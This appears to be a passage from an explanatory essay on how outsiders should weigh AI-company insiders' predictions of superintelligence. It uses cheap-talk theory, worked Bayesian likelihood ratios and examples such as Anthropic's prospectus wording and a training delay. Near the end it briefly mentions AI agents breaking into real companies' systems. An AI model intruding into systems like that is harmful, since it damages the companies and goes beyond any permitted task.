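| Mathematics | Famous problems fall, and AI soon creates important new theories too | Famous problems fall, but the skill carries over poorly to other fields |
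| Software releases | Little change until shortly before, then a rapid rise | A slow rise as firms reorganise |
| GDP | Little effect yet, because laboratories use the best AI first | Little effect yet, because adoption takes decades |

GDP hardly helps to show whether superintelligence is near, since it would probably look much as it does now either way. It is mainly evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed most work. The famous proofs are also less decisive than they seem, because AI could be superhuman at proving theorems for many years before it was superhuman at everything else. They would still be very surprising if AI were about to stall altogether.

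The remaining rows distinguish better between a two-year and a twenty-year wait for superintelligence, but their evidence is currently mixed. Anthropic's doubled pace is what one would expect two years before superintelligence, and few forecasters predicted it. The useless AI-designed tests and the slow growth in OpenAI's real-world horizon fit the longer wait better, though they would also fit the shorter one if these weaknesses disappeared quickly in 2027. Outsiders would learn more from a second measurement at Anthropic than from another famous proof, because a rise in the speed-up from 1.9 in late 2026 to 4 a year later would be hard to reconcile with a twenty-year wait.

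## How much should an insider's prediction change an outsider's mind?

An insider's prediction that superintelligence is near should usually raise an outsider's estimate by a few percentage points. Insiders know things that outsiders don't, but many would probably make the same prediction if superintelligence were decades away. A decision that requires the insider to give something up can deserve more weight, though it is better evidence that the insider is sincere than that the insider is right.

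### What insiders know, and what might bias them

People inside AI companies use models that the public hasn't seen. They know which experiments failed and how much computing power is on order, and most have the technical skill to tell an important result from a minor one. This knowledge is most useful for predicting the next year or two. Hassabis's nearly correct prediction about the Millennium problem, for example, was about his own laboratory's work and looked 18 months ahead. Insider knowledge is less useful for dating superintelligence, which depends on discoveries that nobody inside or outside the companies has made yet.

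Companies sometimes publish part of what they know. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* draws on previously unreported internal data, and Fortune (2026) highlighted its finding that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Outsiders can dispute a specific figure more easily than a hint on a podcast, but Anthropic chose which figures to release.

Money is the most obvious source of bias. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), the AI researcher Kristian Kersting says that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". Bold predictions also help with recruitment, and people who have spent years trying to build superintelligence would like to think they will succeed.

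Even an insider with no shares and no staff to hire may be a poor guide. Sean O hEigeartaigh, who directs an AI research programme at Cambridge, told Barfield that optimists are more likely to take jobs at AI companies. If an insider was optimistic before taking the job, their optimism is weak evidence of what they have seen since.

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman cites a study that shows how much financial interests can matter. Among published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, since a company might only pay to study drugs that already look promising. But an unfavourable report from a drug company would be much more striking than a favourable one, just as an AI executive's admission that progress was slow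 would be more striking than a claim that it was fast.

An AI company's interests can also favour conflicting messages. In June 2026, according to Fortune, Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. A pause would cost the company sales of better models, but it would also hold back its rivals. Kersting thinks warnings can even be a sales pitch, because a company that calls its technology too dangerous for anyone else to run makes everyone dependent on it. But warnings can also hurt the company by giving politicians a reason to regulate and lawyers something to quote in court. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalisation among the company's political risks.

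Readers of Anthropic's share prospectus disagreed about how frankly it described the dangers of AI. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls it an unusually candid warning, with about 69,800 words of risk factors compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" while making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. That would make commercial sense, since investors would like to hear that progress will be fast and the danger manageable. How an outsider should correct for an insider's bias therefore depends on who the insider is addressing and what the insider wants from them, and assuming that every insider exaggerates everything isn't enough.

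### Why cheap talk tells outsiders so little

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) worked out how much a well-informed speaker can convey through cheap talk to a listener who knows the speaker's motives. If the two want the same thing, the speaker can tell the whole truth and the listener can rely on it. If their interests are directly opposed, the listener learns nothing from what the speaker says, as a lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains. If their interests partly overlap, the speaker can be credible only by being vague.

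As an example with invented numbers, suppose the nearness of superintelligence is measured on a scale from 0 (very distant) to 1 (imminent), and outsiders think every value is equally likely. An insider knows the true value but wants outsiders to believe one that is 0.1 higher, perhaps to attract investment. A precise claim won't work, because outsiders would subtract 0.1 from it, so the insider would add 0.2, and so on.

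Two vague messages can work, though. The insider says "near" if the true value is above some cut-off c, and "not near" if it is below. Outsiders who hear "not near" settle on the middle of the lower range, c/2, and those who hear "near" settle on the middle of the upper range, (1 + c)/2. The insider has no reason to cheat if, exactly at the cut-off, both messages are equally attractive. This happens when the value the insider wants outsiders to believe lies halfway between the two midpoints:

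c + 0.1 = ½ × (c/2 + (1 + c)/2)

The solution is c = 0.3, so the insider says "near" 70% of the time. Hearing "near" raises outsiders' estimate only from 0.5 to 0.65, while hearing "not near" would lower it to 0.15. If the insider wanted to raise their estimate by 0.25 or more, c would fall to zero and the insider would say "near" whatever the truth.

The model gives a reason to expect vague phrases like "in sight" from people with something to sell, though real executives probably don't reason this way, and some are vague because they are unsure. Crawford and Sobel also show that talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences get closer, so a remark to a colleague with the same goals should usually be more informative than the same remark to an investor.

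### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. It uses odds, which are the probability of something divided by the probability of its opposite:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The part in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence should change nobody's mind.

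To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2030, which is odds of 0.25. An insider then predicts that it will. Suppose the insider had a 90% chance of making this prediction if it is true and a 60% chance if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the outsider's new odds are 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, or a 27% chance.

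On the same figures, the outsider would learn much more if the insider didn't say that superintelligence is near. The probability of the insider not saying this is 0.1 if superintelligence is near and 0.4 if it isn't, so the outsider's estimate should fall from 20% to about 6%.

Now suppose the insider gives up something valuable, such as a lead over a competitor. Few people do this, so the probabilities are lower, say 0.5 if superintelligence is near and 0.15 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3.3, and the outsider's estimate rises to 45%.

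Even that may be too generous, because a sacrifice only proves what the insider believes, and insiders as a group could be mistaken. Suppose 80% of insiders would believe that superintelligence was near if it were, and 50% would believe it even if it weren't, because optimists take these jobs. Then even proof beyond doubt that an insider believed it would have a likelihood ratio of only 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and would raise an outsider's estimate from 20% to 29%.

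The starting figure of 20% must not already include the evidence. An outsider who reached 20% partly by listening to Altman shouldn't raise it again when Altman says the same thing next month.

### When several insiders agree

If five insiders make independent predictions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the ratios multiply to about 7.6 and the outsider's probability rises from 20% to 65%. If four of them are just repeating the first, it rises only to 27%.

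Goldman proves the second result using the example of a guru with devoted followers. If X and Y both assert a claim H, then

combined ratio = [P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false)] × [P(Y agrees with X | H true) / P(Y agrees with X | H false)]

If Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, the last fraction is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing, whether Y agrees every time or only 40% of the time. Y's agreement counts as extra evidence only if Y might have caught X's mistake, either by doing separate experiments or by looking hard for objections before agreeing.

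The predictions of the five heads of AI companies are only partly independent. The five run separate laboratories and see different unreleased models. But Musk, Altman, Sutskever and Brockman founded OpenAI with others, Amodei and Christiano used to work there, and Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman founded DeepMind. Their companies also use similar methods, so if those methods have a hidden limit, they could all miss it. If every prediction after the first had a ratio of 1.1 instead of 1.5, the five predictions together would raise the outsider's estimate to 35%.

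Agreement is stronger evidence when people disagree about the reasons. Sutskever and Altman both consider superintelligence possible in the early 2030s but disagree about whether a basic insight is still missing, so if both are wrong, it would be for different reasons.

Dependence weakens the evidence from doubters as well. If many of the 76% of AAAI respondents who doubted that scaling would produce AGI got their doubts from the same few critics, their hundreds of answers should count as fewer independent opinions. Goldman points out that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of one another.

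### A podcast remark

Christiano told Patel in November that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies didn't slow down. He might have said this partly because he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, and an alarming forecast helps make that case. He was also reacting largely to METR's assessment and the new mathematics, both of which are published. Someone who has already taken both into account should change their mind only to the extent that they trust Christiano's interpretation of them.

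On the other hand, he used to give much lower odds, and his seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board gives him some reason not to frighten people about OpenAI's work. A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems fair. That would raise an outsider's estimate from 20% to 33%, or by less if they have already read METR's assessment.

Altman's podcast remark in July that the singularity had begun should barely change an outsider's mind (a likelihood ratio close to 1). He had written much the same a year earlier, and would probably have said it in any year when AI was improving quickly.

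### A securities filing

Anthropic rewrote one paragraph of its prospectus twice in 15 days, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, shows by comparing the versions.

| Version | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards |
| November 2 | It had failed to notice one in the past, and "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress accelerated by AI |
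| November 10 | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models |

The last version is more informative about superintelligence than a doubled pace alone. Zinner explains that Anthropic's policy also requires the trend to seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. But the day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to being able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Being able to do so is roughly the standard for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), so Anthropic was not claiming to have built one.

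A securities filing is stronger evidence than cheap talk but falls short of proof. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* puts cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, at one end of a range. At the other end are statements that listeners can verify, so speakers can hide facts but cannot lie. Anthropic risks lawsuits if it misleads investors in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but it didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. The cover also makes clear that no regulator vouched for the document's accuracy.

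At least two things besides the legal incentive to list every risk could explain the change of wording. First, Anthropic was trying to sell shares, and IT之家's *Anthropic警示* (2026) mentions the suspicion that talk of self-improving AI was partly promotion. A week after the November 10 version, Anthropic was planning to sell 801 million shares at $70–78 each, which would have raised about $56–63 billion. Second, METR had published its assessment on November 5, so Anthropic may have been updating its wording to reflect evidence that was already public.

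Someone who had never heard of METR's assessment might reasonably give the filing a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise their estimate from 20% to 33%. For someone who had already taken the assessment into account, a ratio of 1.2 seems closer to right, and would raise the estimate from 20% to 23%.

### A costly decision

Jacob Coxon gave up a lucrative career when he left the AI industry in September (State of AI, *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us*, 2026), so his sincerity is hard to doubt. But he resigned because he thought the companies were being reckless, and someone could quit over that even if they didn't expect superintelligence until 2045.

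News outlets also cover the few researchers who resign and not the thousands who stay. Suppose AI companies employ 5,000 researchers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of quitting with a public warning in a given year if superintelligence is near and a 1 in 2,000 chance if it isn't. Such a resignation by one particular researcher, chosen in advance, would have a likelihood ratio of 2. But the chance that *at least one* of the 5,000 resigns this way is 99% if superintelligence is near and 92% if it isn't, a ratio of only 1.08. A sharp rise in such resignations would be better evidence than any single one.

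Anthropic's six-week training delay is less open to this problem, because only a handful of companies could have made such a decision. Anthropic's shares were also already trading, so the delay can't have been a way to raise the offer price. But Anthropic had other reasons to delay. AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems, which would justify better security even if superintelligence were twenty years away. The delay also brought good publicity and may help Anthropic argue for laws that would slow its rivals. A ratio of about 1.5 therefore seems more realistic than the 3.3 in the worked example. At that ratio, the delay tells us about as much as an ordinary prediction does about when superintelligence will arrive, although it is much better evidence that Anthropic thinks its next models could be dangerous.

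### What if the probabilities are only guesses?

These figures are guesses, and someone who wants a particular answer could choose ones that produce it. One way to deal with this is to vary the figures and see which conclusions still hold.

| Starting estimate | After one prediction (ratio 1.5) | After a costly act (ratio 3.3) | After five independent predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 15% | 29% |
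| 20% | 27% | 45% | 65% |
| 50% | 60% | 77% | 88% |

An outsider's starting estimate affects their conclusion more than any single insider's prediction does. Two people who begin at 5% and 50% will still be far apart after hearing the same prediction, and both can be reasoning correctly.

The other important guess is how likely the insider would be to make the prediction if it were false. If that probability is 0.8 instead of 0.6, the outsider's estimate rises from 20% to only 22%. If the probability is 0.3, the estimate rises to 43%. This question therefore deserves more effort than whether the insider is clever or well informed.

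For a given likelihood ratio r, there is also a limit to how far anyone's estimate can rise, whatever it was at first:

largest possible rise = (√r − 1) / (√r + 1)

A ratio of 1.5 can move a probability by at most about 10 percentage points, and a ratio of 3.3 by at most about 29. Someone who goes from 20% to 60% after one interview is assuming that the insider was six times as likely to make the prediction if it were true as if it were false, and few people would defend that ratio if they saw it written down.

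### Should outsiders just ignore insiders?

There is a respectable case for ignoring insiders' predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over roughly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the experts did little better than chance and worse than simple rules that continued recent trends. Famous experts were, if anything, less accurate than obscure ones. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi draws on similar research to argue that experts are prone to much the same biases as novices.

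Tetlock's later work found that good forecasters tend to start from a base rate, which is how often similar things have happened, then adjust it for the case at hand. Confident predictions of human-level machines have a poor base rate, since all those whose deadlines have passed have failed. But a base rate depends on which past cases someone chooses. Superforecasters are good at using base rates, yet AI's gold at the Mathematical Olympiad still surprised them.

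People who use the models every day are presumably more likely to predict superintelligence soon if they have seen signs of it, so their predictions are some evidence. Ignoring insiders completely would mean giving them a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, as if they were equally likely to make the prediction either way. Tetlock's experts were mostly forecasting events that nobody could observe in advance, while an AI researcher who says that work is speeding up is partly describing their own workplace.

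Mowshowitz has a point that people didn't need to wait for METR to take the companies' claims about their pace seriously. Anyone who dismissed those claims as marketing did worse than someone who gave them a little weight. But it was reasonable to give METR more weight than the companies, because METR would probably have published a disappointing result if it had found one.

Outsiders can also learn over time which insiders to trust. Goldman uses the example of an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Only an astronomer can predict it today, but anyone there on the day will be able to check the prediction. Insiders' predictions about next year's models also become easy to check once the year has passed, and insiders who are repeatedly right deserve more weight on similar questions. Nobody has that kind of record for superintelligence itself, because it can arrive only once.

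A non-expert can also compare experts by following their debates. Goldman suggests noticing whether one side keeps answering the other's objections while its own go unanswered. He warns against judging by how quickly or smoothly people reply, since a skilled debater can sound well informed without being so. This is a particular danger with chief executives, because they get a lot of practice at speaking in public.

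### Questions to ask about a new prediction

1. What exactly does the speaker expect, by what date and with what probability?
2. Would the speaker probably have said the same thing if superintelligence were twenty years away?
3. What does the speaker know that the public doesn't, and is it about the next model or the next decade?
4. What does the speaker want from this audience?
5. Did the speaker give anything up, and could there be another reason for doing so?
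6. Is the prediction based on new evidence, or on a report that everyone has already read?
7. How did the speaker's earlier predictions turn out, and were they about anything similar?
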